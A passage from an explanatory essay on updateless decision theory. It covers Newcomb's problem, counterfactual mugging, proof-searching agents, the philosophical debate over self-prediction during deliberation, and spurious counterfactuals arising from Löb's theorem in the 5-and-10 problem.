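# Updateless decision theory and agents that revise their plans after predicting themselves

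## What is updateless decision theory, and why does its agent reason about its own output?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is one proposal in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. An updateless agent follows the policy that seems best given its prior beliefs, the ones it held before it observed anything. A policy is a complete rule that specifies an action for everything the agent might observe or work out. Under more familiar theories, the agent observes first, revises its beliefs, and then picks the action that seems best. UDT developed after 2009 on the forum LessWrong, mostly in posts and technical reports, and nobody has yet fully formalized it.

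The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. An agent stands before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

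The two theories that dominate the academic debate disagree about this problem. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sum up evidential decision theory as choosing the action with the best news value. Learning that one has taken only the opaque box is good news, since the predictor has then very probably filled it. If the agent supposes that it takes one box, it expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it supposes that it takes both, it expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So evidential decision theorists take one box. Causal decision theorists count only what the act causes, and nothing the agent does now can move money into or out of the opaque box. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking it alone has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is,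 so causal decision theorists take both.

### Choosing before looking

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) starts with the program S that makes the agent's choice. S has access to its own source code and receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output string. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other string Z. Most immediately, any program that calls S with input X receives Y. The output also has consequences for programs that never call S but are logically related to it, such as a rewritten version that always gives the same answer, or a program that returns only the first bit of that answer. An accurate predictor is related to S in this way. Whatever she computes about the agent must agree with what S returns, so S can treat her prediction as depending on its own output.

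Dai's agent cares about a list of world programs and has a utility function over the ways they might run. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution P_Y over execution histories E, and it returns the Y with the highest value of Σ P_Y(E) × utility(E). These probabilities concern facts that follow from the source code but that the agent has not yet computed, which is now called logical uncertainty. Dai left the probabilities to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called the handling of such uncertainty an open problem. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, still described it as unformalised in January 2025.

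The agent does not update in the sense that S never removes the worlds its input rules out or rescales the probabilities of the rest. Worlds that the output does not affect drop out of the comparison. The agent still uses evidence. In one of Dai's examples, it must state the probability that each ball drawn from an urn is red, and it earns a logarithmic score. The urn starts with five red balls and five white. The best rule, judged before the first draw, is to give the share of red among the balls still in the urn. After one red ball, the agent therefore moves from 1/2 to 4/9, as a Bayesian would.

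*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails. An agent that updates on this result sees only a $100 loss and refuses. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2010) explains that the decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, which have equal weight, and that learning the coin landed tails doesn't change those weights.

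Causal and evidential agents would also have wanted to pay if someone had asked them early enough. As LessWrong explains, the evidential agent would have to be asked before it sees the coin. The causal agent would have to be asked before Omega takes the scan it uses for its prediction, because after that the agent believes it can't influence the simulation.

Dai's first version chose an output only for the input the agent had received. The following year, he found that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees a coin land and may ask for $10 or $20. It gets nothing if a simulation of the same agent, shown the other face of the coin, would have asked for a different sum. An agent that chooses only its answer to heads has to guess its answer to tails, and if its prior favors $10 for tails, it will ask for $10 for heads too. An agent that chooses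 its whole policy at once doesn't have to guess. Asking for $20 on both faces yields $20, asking for $10 on both yields $10, and a mixed policy yields nothing. Since that change, "updateless" has normally meant choosing a policy.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that an agent that selects policies can always choose one that responds to every observation exactly as an updating agent would, whereas an updating agent cannot always imitate a policy-selecting one. This is a general argument for selecting policies, since an agent that does so can expect to do at least as well, judged by the prior. Once the coin has landed tails, however, the agent is $100 poorer, and critics and defenders of UDT mostly disagree about whether that matters.

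The disagreement is sharpest in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor adds the million if she expects the agent to take one box on seeing it full. Here an evidential agent takes both boxes too, since it can already see the money and its choice gives it no further evidence about what the boxes contain. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that such agents can expect about $11,000, while an agent committed to leaving the $1,000 whenever the million is there can expect $990,010. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, grants that one-boxers mostly leave with a million but still holds that taking both is rational, because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered a similar complaint about the original problem, that it rewards irrationality. They argue that the predictor responds only to what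 the agent will do, and that any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box. Both sides accept the payoffs, and whichever is right, anyone who tries to write a program that chooses by the logical consequences of its own output still faces the difficulties with self-prediction.

### The agent and its world as programs

To see those difficulties one has to open Dai's black box. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced the unspecified intuition with a search for proofs. His set-up has two programs. The agent program A returns an action, and the world program U calls A and returns a utility. For Newcomb's problem, with 1 for taking the opaque box alone and 2 for taking both, U can look like this:

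```
U():
    predicted = A()
    opaque = 1000000 if predicted is 1, otherwise 0
    chosen = A()
    return opaque if chosen is 1, otherwise opaque + 1000
```

The first call stands for the prediction and the second for the choice. This predictor never errs, because she runs the agent itself. Both programs are deterministic, and A has their source code. Since the agent observes nothing before it chooses, its policy here is a single action.

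The search needs a formal system, which is a list of axioms with fixed rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The standard choice is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition, multiplication and reasoning by induction. It can express claims about programs because one can encode a program and each step of its run as numbers, which turns "A returns 1" into a statement of arithmetic. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, so a machine can check it. A machine can also find proofs by going through every possible text in order of length and keeping those that pass the check. A formal system is sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness implies consistency, since a statement and its negation can't both be true.

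Slepnev's agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "A()=a implies U()=u", where a is an action and u a utility. It then returns the action from the theorem with the highest u. In Newcomb's problem, two such theorems are easy to find. If A returns 1, both calls to A in U return 1, the opaque box is full, and U returns 1,000,000. If A returns 2, the opaque box is empty and U returns 1,000. Neither proof requires examining A's code. The first theorem has the higher utility, so the agent returns 1.

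One of these theorems has a false premise, because A returns 1 and never 2. In logic an implication with a false premise counts as true whatever comes after it, so "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" is true, but so is "A()=2 implies U()=5,000,000". It looks as though the agent could talk itself into anything. Slepnev's reply is that the theorem the agent acts on cannot be one of the empty ones, because by acting on it the agent makes its premise true. Imagine that the search did turn up a proof of "A()=2 implies U()=5,000,000". That would be the highest utility on the list, the agent would return 2, and U would then have to return 5,000,000. But U pays 1,000 to an agent that returns 2. The system would have proved a falsehood, and a sound system never does. What protects the agent is the gap between truth and provability: endless absurd implications about the untaken action are true, and the agent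 acts only on those it can prove. (Provable ones that hold merely because the agent does not take the action also exist in some set-ups, under the name of spurious counterfactuals.)

Similar reasoning shows that A must return 1. If it returned 2, soundness would allow only one provable utility for action 2, the actual 1,000, and A would have chosen action 1 instead because of the theorem that action 1 yields 1,000,000. Readers worked through a version of this argument in the comments under Slepnev's post, and one of them asked why A can't also prove that it returns 1, and get into trouble. They concluded that the argument relies on the consistency of the formal system, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The argument is therefore available to an outsider who trusts Peano arithmetic, but not to the agent, which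 works strictly within it.

Slepnev described the construction as completely impractical, and no one would choose boxes by listing every proof up to a given length. It also works only if the maximum length is long enough to include proofs of the useful theorems, so the available computing time matters. The construction is valuable because it shows that a deterministic program with full access to its own code can consider several actions and choose among them by their consequences, even though it was only ever going to take one.

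### What such an agent controls

It is still strange to call this control, because U takes no input and its code determines its output before anyone runs it. One could even paste the code of A into U, leaving a single program with nothing to adjust. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, accepts this but answers that the agent has not derived U's output from its code and often cannot. Statements about the agent's own decision, such as "A()=1", are unusual because the agent normally cannot infer whether they are true, yet it can make them true or false as it likes. By settling one of them, it also settles whatever follows from it, including the value of U.

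The agent should look for logical consequences of its output rather than for the places where U calls it, because a predictor can match that output without calling the agent. Suppose the predictor runs another program, B, which always returns the same value as A but has entirely different code. An agent that counted only the remaining call to A as its point of influence would hold the prediction fixed and take both boxes, as a causal decision theorist does. If the proof-searching agent can prove that A and B return the same value, it derives the same two theorems as before and takes one box. Nesov therefore wants the agent to work out for itself what depends on its choice, since a list supplied in the problem statement may omit the predictor. The proof search can also find dependencies missed by the simpler method of replacing every visible call to A with a constant and running the result.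 Slepnev conceded that it adds little when U depends on A only through visible calls.

Nesov calls this pair of theorems a "moral argument" for returning 1. The pair gives the agent a reason to return 1 without stating that it will. Proving "A()=1" also requires proving that the search finds the pair and that nothing else in the search leads the agent to a different action.

Much of the trouble with these agents comes from blurring distinctions like that one, so we define four terms here. The policy is the agent's complete rule for acting, including in situations it never meets. The act is what the agent finally does; for A, it is the returned value, which can't be revised. An intention is a plan the agent has before it acts and can still change. If A has found both theorems and noted down 1 as its answer with half the search still to run, it intends to return 1, but a theorem with a higher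 utility would overturn that plan. A self-prediction is the agent's conclusion, proved or merely probable, about which action it will take. An intention and a self-prediction can differ, as when someone sincerely intends to get up at six but predicts from her past behavior that she won't.

In Slepnev's program, a self-prediction would be a theorem reading "A()=1" or "A()=2", and nothing in the search procedure excludes one. Gödel's theorem blocks the argument given above, but there are others. Because A eventually stops, a line-by-line record of its run is a proof of what it returns, and Peano arithmetic contains that proof. This proof is too long for the search to reach because it has to retrace the entire search, but a shorter one might be within reach. This raises the question of what the agent should do if the search finds a proof of its own action while it can still return either value.

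## Can an agent predict its own choice while it is still choosing?

Some philosophers would say that a genuine chooser never faces the problem of a proof that turns up too early. On their view, an agent that knows what it will do has nothing left to decide, so an agent that is still deciding can't know what it will do. The slogan for this view, "deliberation crowds out prediction", comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, whose paper *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends it against Wlodek Rabinowicz.

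*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent facing a choice gives none of its options a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all, so it can't think itself 70% likely to pick the soup. Both theses cover only the options open to the agent now. Levi lets an agent assign probabilities to its own later choices, as it does to other people's. He also presents the strong thesis as a claim about good reasoning. An agent could assign probabilities to its current options without contradicting itself, but it would have no use for them.

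The dispute matters for Newcomb's problem. Suppose that whichever prediction the predictor makes, it comes true 99% of the time. If q is the agent's probability that the predictor predicted one-boxing, then the agent's probability of one-boxing must be 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). The agent needs q to work out how likely the opaque box is to be full given each act, but any value of q implies a probability for the agent's own act. Levi concludes that this is not a proper decision problem. Rabinowicz thinks the thesis is less damaging, because an agent can know how likely each outcome is given an act without having any probability for the act. The usual calculation, which values one-boxing at $990,000, needs only these conditional probabilities, because it treats 99% as the chance of a correct prediction given the agent's act.

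### Betting on one's own act

The main arguments for the strong thesis start from a standard way of measuring belief. An agent that would pay at most $90 for a ticket that pays $200 if it rains, and would sell the ticket for no less than $90, has a betting rate on rain of 90/200, or 0.45. Many theorists take that rate to be the agent's probability of rain.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that agents have no betting rates for their own options, and Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument with numbers. Suppose an agent values act B at 4 units more than act A, and is offered a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15. Winning would bring a net gain of 5, which outweighs B's advantage of 4, so the agent takes the bet and does A. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, the net gain is only 2, so B remains better and the agent declines. The ratio of price to prize is two to three in both cases, so an agent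 with a betting rate for A should accept both bets or decline both, but this agent's choice depends only on the size of the net gain.

Rabinowicz objects that the argument requires the agent to be certain it will do A once it has taken the first bet, and the weak thesis forbids such a confident prediction of its own choice. A more careful version of the argument requires only that the offer of a bet makes A more likely, so that the offer changes the probability it was meant to measure. But a bet offered today on something the agent will do next month has the same effect, and most defenders of the thesis want to keep probabilities for future acts. They could imagine an agent that forgets the bet as soon as it has made it. This would preserve betting rates for future acts but not for current ones, since an agent that bets and acts at the same moment has no time to forget.

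Rabinowicz accepts that result but denies that it shows anything about belief. He concludes that bets are a bad measure of belief whenever the offer changes what the agent believes. He also describes an arrangement that would avoid this problem. The agent agrees to trade a bet on A with price C and prize S before it learns whether it will buy or sell, so the deal gives it no motive to do A or to avoid it. Buying is worth P(A)S − C and selling is worth C − P(A)S. An agent that judges the deal by the worse of these two values will accept only if neither is negative, which requires P(A) = C/S. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about which side of a bet they will be on, and under some rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's own, the agent should refuse.

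In Levi's argument, an agent prefers a to b and is offered a bet that gives it a prize S if it does a. If it buys the bet at any price up to S and then does a, it does at least as well as it would by doing a without the bet. Its fair price for the bet is therefore S, so its betting rate on a is 1 and it must be certain that it will do a. By the weak thesis, b is then no longer one of its options. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice, so the rules of rational choice would never rule out an available option. Levi finds this intolerable and blames the assumption that the agent had probabilities for a and b.

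Rabinowicz replies that an agent can want a package without wanting one part of it on its own. A motorist stuck behind a slow truck may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answers that there is no room for this doubt, because the agent controls the whole package, and that an agent considering the bet on its own has stopped deliberating about *a*. Levi seems right about the case he describes, but he grants that his argument holds only if probabilities are betting rates, and Rabinowicz rejects that premise.

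Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the disagreement to the premise that having a degree of belief simply means being disposed to accept some gambles and refuse others. Frank Ramsey, who set out the betting approach in 1926, held this view. A gamble on "I will do A" adds a reward to doing A, so the agent's response reveals what it wants, not what it expects. Within Ramsey's model, the strong thesis therefore holds for current acts. Liu and Price add that it fails in other models that are easy to build, such as one where a digital assistant keeps forecasting the agent's behavior and its forecasts count among the agent's credences. The betting arguments establish that one can't measure these probabilities in the usual way, but the agent may still have them.

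### Whether such a probability has any use

Spohn also argues, more simply, that a decision maker picks the act it likes best however probable that act is, so there is no point in giving acts probabilities. Rabinowicz answers that a belief shouldn't be discarded just because it is useless. An agent may have had good evidence yesterday about what it would choose today, and starting to deliberate doesn't refute that evidence. The probability can also save effort, since an option that looks both unattractive and unlikely deserves less thought.

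His best example is Death in Damascus. Death waits in one of two cities, and the agent believes that Death predicts people's choices well. As the agent leans towards one city, it becomes more confident that it will go there, and so more confident that Death is there too. That gives it a reason to prefer the other city, where the same problem arises. One can't describe this agent's trouble without assigning a probability to its own act. Spohn replied, in private correspondence, that decision theory doesn't describe the process of deliberation at all. Joyce (2009) disagrees in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. He holds that agents should act on their evaluations only once they have used all the available evidence about what their acts would cause, and in cases like this one, that includes evidence about what they are likely to do. In Newcomb's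 problem, by contrast, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes whatever the probabilities are.

Joyce had answered Levi directly in 2002. In his view, an agent makes up its mind by becoming more and more confident that it will decide on A. This isn't wishful thinking, because beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, so whichever belief the agent settles on will have evidence in its favor. Joyce infers that a deliberating agent may ignore its earlier evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price argue that Joyce thereby concedes most of what Levi wanted, since by "prediction" Levi means a belief that rests on evidence of that kind. They compare this to ordinary belief. A person who wonders whether she believes it is raining looks at the sky rather than examining her own mind, and in the same way a person who wonders what she is about to do considers the reasons for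 doing it.

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Alan Hájek (2016) rejects the thesis and the arguments for it from agency, betting and decision theory, as well as Levi's argument that the rules of choice would become vacuous. He also points out that an agent with no probabilities for its own choices would lack probabilities for events that depend on them. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife's worrying either. Both probabilities would also have to vanish when he begins to deliberate and return when he finishes, although he has learned nothing at the start that would justify the change.

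Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are common. Their example is Miss Marple, who was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is now thinking it over in the garden. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she has no new figure yet. The comparison makes the gaps look less strange, but it only partly answers Hájek, because Marple has new evidence to absorb and a person choosing a holiday may have none.

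The strong thesis therefore holds for anyone who defines probability by betting, but otherwise it looks more like a choice of vocabulary. Spohn's claim that act probabilities play no part in ranking acts also holds in ordinary cases, but not where the agent's likely choice is evidence about what its acts would cause. The weak thesis needs separate treatment because an agent might have intermediate probabilities for its options and still be unable to choose an option it was certain it would take.

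### Deciding and predicting

Hieronymi (2026), in the draft *Prediction and Decision*, argues that certainty is no obstacle either. She starts from the reasons people use to predict and to decide. A player who predicts that she will lose a match has answered the question of whether she will lose, using evidence such as her opponent's record. A player who decides to throw the match also expects to lose, but she formed that expectation by deciding whether to lose, based on considerations in favor of losing.

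Answering the question of what an agent will do doesn't answer the question of what to do, or vice versa. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who implant a chip in someone's brain and tell her that they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them and so predicts the walk, but to walk intentionally she still has to decide to, for reasons such as the fine weather. The prediction can be one of those reasons. For example, she may decide to leave now because she'll be going anyway and would rather not wait around.

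On Hieronymi's account, defenders of the weak thesis confuse a certain future with one that the agent can't affect. Someone whose genetic condition gives her a 30% chance of terminal illness, whatever she does, faces an uncertain future that she can't affect, so she has nothing to decide. Someone who is sure she will marry her partner faces a certain future that depends on her decision, and it would be absurd for her to skip the decision because she already knows its outcome. Levi's defenders can reply that she is certain because she has already decided. Hieronymi therefore adds a case where the certainty comes from someone else. A trusted friend assures a woman that she will adopt a child. The woman believes it, but she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects she will, so she keeps thinking and eventually decides to adopt, without ever having to give up the prediction. The case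 seems coherent, and it is enough to refute the weak thesis in its general form.

Self-prediction becomes a problem when people expect to do something other than what they judge best. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (White 2020) describes a friend who admits that he has better uses for a windfall than gambling it away, but says he is simply predicting that he will gamble. He treats his own conduct as something to speculate about when it is his to decide. Hieronymi discusses two versions of White's character Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. The first betrays a friend's secret today because he will let it slip sooner or later and might as well enjoy the attention. The second tells it today, in harmless company, because he expects that he would otherwise blurt it out where it would do far more damage. Both reason from the same self-prediction, but only the first seems to be making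 excuses. So the rule by which an agent responds to predictions about itself matters, and UDT offers a way to evaluate such rules.

### A prediction as one more input

UDT doesn't have to settle which probabilities an agent may have while deliberating. A policy covers the agent's own conclusions as well as its observations, so an updateless agent can treat a self-prediction such as "I am going to take one box" like any other input and ask which response to it looks best in advance. The agent compares policies by what would follow from having each one. It can do this without assigning a probability to having any of them, and to that extent UDT agrees with Spohn.

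In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before it acts. The predictor still puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent will take that box alone. The agent knows this, so it can infer from a full box that she predicted it would take one box, and from an empty box that she predicted it would take both. She wants her prediction to be accurate after the agent has seen it.

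With two possible sights and two possible acts, the agent has four policies.

| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Accurate predictions | Payoff if the prediction is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Takes one | Takes one | "One box" only | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Takes both | Takes both | "Both boxes" only | $1,000 |
| Do as predicted | Takes one | Takes both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
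| Do the opposite | Takes both | Takes one | None | None possible |

To fill in the table, we check whether each prediction comes true. For an agent that always one-boxes, the predictor is right if she fills the box and wrong if she leaves it empty. So an accurate predictor fills it, and the agent gets $1,000,000. An agent that always two-boxes would get $1,001,000 if the box were full, but then the prediction would be wrong. So an accurate predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

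A policy can be treated as a function f that turns a prediction p into an act f(p). A prediction is accurate if f(p) = p, which makes it a fixed point of f. When there are two possible acts, a policy that ignores the prediction has exactly one fixed point. Doing as predicted has two, because both predictions are self-fulfilling, and doing the opposite has none, because both are self-defeating. With three possible acts, 8 of the 27 possible policies have no fixed point.

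### Agents that do the opposite

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) describes a machine that predicts people's behavior with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see the prediction. Bob, a rebel, avoids an act if the machine rates it at least 50% likely and does it otherwise. Researchers ask the machine what Bob will do once he has seen its answer, and no answer can be right. Askell argues that three assumptions cannot all be true: that some process predicts every process accurately, that some process always defies the prediction it receives, and that the two can be run together. She finds it hard to deny that Bob can rebel when the prediction comes from someone else. Self-prediction may be different, because Bob might be unable to avoid accurately predicting his act after he settles on it and before he does it, in which case he could never defy his own prediction.

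A machine with no free will or mind can do the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. Oldenquist (1967), in the encyclopedia entry *Self-Prediction*, describes a machine that can do x or y and accepts predictions on punched cards. It does x when the card reads "machine will do y", and y when the card reads "machine will do x". Its operator knows what it will do for each card and can predict its next move correctly if she keeps the prediction to herself, but she can't feed it a true card. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is in the same position with an agent that sees her prediction and does the opposite. She may know the agent's whole policy and still have no way to fill the box that matches what the agent will then do.

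The rule so far doesn't say what the predictor does when neither prediction would be right, so the problem is incomplete for this one policy. Suppose she fills the box with probability r in that case. The contrary agent takes both boxes if it finds the million and only the empty box if it doesn't, so it expects r × $1,001,000. r would have to be above 99.9% to beat the $1,000,000 from always one-boxing. If she always leaves the box empty in that case, the agent gets nothing. Being unpredictable is no advantage in itself, although designers of proof-based agents use contrariness for another purpose in the chicken rule, under which an agent takes an action at once if its formal system proves that it won't.

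### Two predictions that would both come true

Doing as predicted has the opposite problem, because either prediction would turn out to be accurate. The predictor therefore can't choose between filling the box and leaving it empty on accuracy alone, and the agent's payoff depends on which she picks. If she fills the box with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which is $500,500 at q = 1/2. The policy does as well as always one-boxing only if she is certain to fill the box.

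These two policies differ only in what the agent does on seeing an empty box. An agent that always one-boxes would then refuse a visible $1,000 and get nothing. But because it would refuse, a prediction that it will take both boxes would be false, so an accurate predictor never leaves the box empty. An agent that judged each act only after looking would never choose to refuse, because once it sees the empty box, refusing costs $1,000 and gains nothing. The updateless agent evaluates the response before looking and takes into account how it affects what the agent will see.

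The best policy depends on exactly what the predictor asks. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues analyze, she asks only what the agent would do if it saw the million. That question has one right answer for every policy, including doing the opposite of what she predicts. The agent's response to an empty box no longer affects whether the box is empty, so it may as well take the $1,000 when it sees one. If she is right 99% of the time, doing as predicted is worth $10 more on average than always one-boxing, because the agent gets $1,000 in the 1% of cases where she wrongly leaves the box empty. Doing the opposite is the worst policy, with an average payoff of $10,010.

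Liu and Price quote Joyce as holding that reasoning of the form "I am likely to A, so I should A" is always fallacious. The policy that wins by $10 has the agent do whatever the box predicts, but it doesn't commit this fallacy, because it is justified by its payoffs and not by how likely the act is. A prediction can also be relevant to what an agent wants. Askell notes that Bob may simply enjoy defying predictions, in which case it makes sense for him to take them into account.

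### Revision as part of the policy

Suppose an agent plans to take one box and calculates that the plan is worth $1,000,000 under the first rule, where the predictor must be right about what the agent actually does. Suppose the agent also tends to reconsider after seeing what is in the box, and then takes whatever pays more. It would take both boxes whether it saw a full box, to get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, or an empty one, to get $1,000 instead of nothing. Its policy is therefore to always two-box, so an accurate predictor leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000 because its calculation was correct for an agent that would stick to the plan, and it would not.

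The agent made its mistake before it saw anything, when it evaluated the plan without accounting for its habit of revising. The predictor responds to what the agent will finally do, which depends on that habit as much as on the original plan. An updateless agent therefore has to include the habit in its evaluation. If it can choose how it will respond to second thoughts, it should make that choice as part of the plan. Otherwise, it should value the plan at $1,000 and look for a different one.

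Even when the box is opaque, an agent that trusts the predictor can infer what is inside by predicting its own choice. If it concludes "I will take one box", it can infer that the million is there, just as if it had seen it. If it then decides that it may as well take the extra $1,000, it makes its prediction false. If it concludes "I will take both", it infers that the box is empty and has no reason to change its mind. For an agent that reasons like this, the only stable self-prediction is that it will take both boxes, which earns it $1,000. An agent that takes one box whatever it predicts also has only one accurate self-prediction, that it will take one box, and it earns $1,000,000.

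An agent that already knows its policy can also avoid a regress that Oldenquist describes. Someone who tries to predict her own decision from its causes has to allow for the effect of the prediction, then for the effect of having allowed for it, and so on without end. An agent that knows its policy only needs to check which of the two candidate predictions would still be true once believed.

But an agent that is still choosing its policy doesn't have that knowledge yet, and it might work out which policy it is about to choose. In the table, the prediction also comes from outside the process that selects the agent's act, whether from a glass box, a friend or an earlier calculation. In Slepnev's program, the same search that might find a proof of the agent's action also selects the action.

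## What goes wrong when an agent proves its action before taking it?

Suppose that, before A returns anything, the search finds a proof that A will not return some action. The formal system can then prove any claim about the consequences of that action. For example, suppose A can return 5 or 10, and "A()≠10" has a proof. The proof of "if A()=10 then U()=0" starts by assuming that A()=10. This contradicts "A()≠10", and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including U()=0. The derivation adds only a few lines to the proof of "A()≠10" and doesn't depend on what U does, so the same argument would also prove "if A()=10 then U()=1,000,000".

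A spurious counterfactual is a provable statement of the form "if A takes a, the utility is u" that holds only because A does not take a. Soares and Fallenstein show in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* how such a statement can mislead an algorithm that ranks actions by proofs. In their example, a world pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and a fixed program always returns Low. The algorithm is meant to find the best action for that program. Starting with the highest payoff, it checks each action in turn and returns the first one that provably leads to the payoff being considered. Because the program provably doesn't return Med, there is a proof that "if it returns Med, the payoff is 3", so the algorithm returns Med if it checks Med before High.

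Anyone can see from its code that this program never returns Med. An agent that examines itself doesn't start with such an obvious fact, but it can still have the same problem because of Löb's theorem.

### Five dollars or ten

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that wants money may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and nothing else is at stake. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give code for an agent that gets this wrong. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

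```
U():
    return A()

A():
    for some time, search for proofs of statements of the form
        "(if A()=5 then U()=x) and (if A()=10 then U()=y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

The agent takes the five if its proof search goes on long enough. This happens even though the design looks safe, since the agent takes the ten unless it has a proof that the five is better.

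The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Peano arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs, such as "if P is provable, then P", which means that a proof of P can be trusted. Löb showed that if Peano arithmetic proves this statement for some P, it also proves P itself.

The proof uses a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can check its own proofs, so it proves that S is provable, and from this and S it proves P. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable". With the starting assumption "if P is provable, then P", this gives "if S is provable, then P". This is S, so S is provable. The system can therefore prove that S is provable, and hence P.

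Now let P be the statement "(if A()=5 then U()=5) and (if A()=10 then U()=0)".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the search would reach.
2. Then A finds this proof, or an earlier one with x greater than y, and returns 5 either way.
3. U returns whatever A returns, so U()=5 and the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the code of A and U, so the system can prove it too.
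6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. A finds a proof and returns 5.

The agent would get $10 if it took the ten, but it has a valid proof that taking the ten pays nothing. It takes the five because of this proof, and the proof is valid because it takes the five. Further thought doesn't help because no step contains a mistake, and experience doesn't help because the agent never takes the ten and so never learns what it pays. Demski and Garrabrant compare this with a person who knows that she will take the $10. She might say something absurd if asked what would have happened had she taken the $5, such as that she would have to be blind. Her belief is harmless because it concerns the worse option, but the agent's belief keeps it from taking the better one.

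Löb's theorem needs little more than a system that can reason about its own proofs and form sentences like S. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow such sentences, and offers two logics that avoid the problem. But for an agent that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the conditions behind the theorem are facts about what arithmetic can prove, so we can't drop them without changing the system the agent reasons in.

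### Why the agent can't refute its own proof

Many readers expect a different failure, in which an agent facing Newcomb's problem proves that it will take one box. The statement "If I take both, I get ten billion dollars" then has a false premise and so becomes provable. The agent acts on it and takes both boxes, which makes its first proof wrong. LessWrong's entry *5-and-10* describes similar reasoning about the two bills. The agent concludes that it will never choose the $5, infers that choosing it would lead to any amount of money, and therefore chooses it.

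If an agent A uses a sound proof system, it can't act against a proof of what it will do, as Nesov replied to a reader who raised the objection. If the system proves that A takes one box, then A takes one box, and anything else that A proves and acts on must lead it to the same act. For example, A might prove that taking both boxes would cost it $300, but it can't prove that taking both would bring ten billion dollars and then act on that. A's reason for taking one box may still be a stupid one.

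Once an agent has proved what it will do, it can't change that action in light of a later theorem, as it could change an intention. The agent A, like Nesov's constant programs, has only one output, so a proof of "A()=1" rules out any other action. If an agent would respond to any proof of its action by doing something else, then no such proof exists. The chicken rule is designed to use this fact.

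The soundness of the proof system also explains why the harmful spurious counterfactuals are pessimistic. LessWrong's entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines them as "spuriously low evaluations" of an action. If an agent acted on a spuriously high evaluation, the theorem's premise would be true and the theorem itself would be false, which can't happen in a sound system.

Carelessly writing the agent's decision rule into its axioms leads to a contradiction. A reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* proposed an axiom under which the agent doesn't take an action if another action implies a higher utility. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000, so the axiom yields "A()≠2". But then "if A()=2 then U()=2,000,000" is also provable, because its premise is false, and the same axiom yields "A()≠1", leaving the agent no action. Nesov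 objected that a rule connecting arguments with actions should stay outside the theory in which the agent looks for arguments. Slepnev's program avoids the contradiction because it responds only to the theorems its search finds, while the axiom applies to every true implication.

### Which proof comes first

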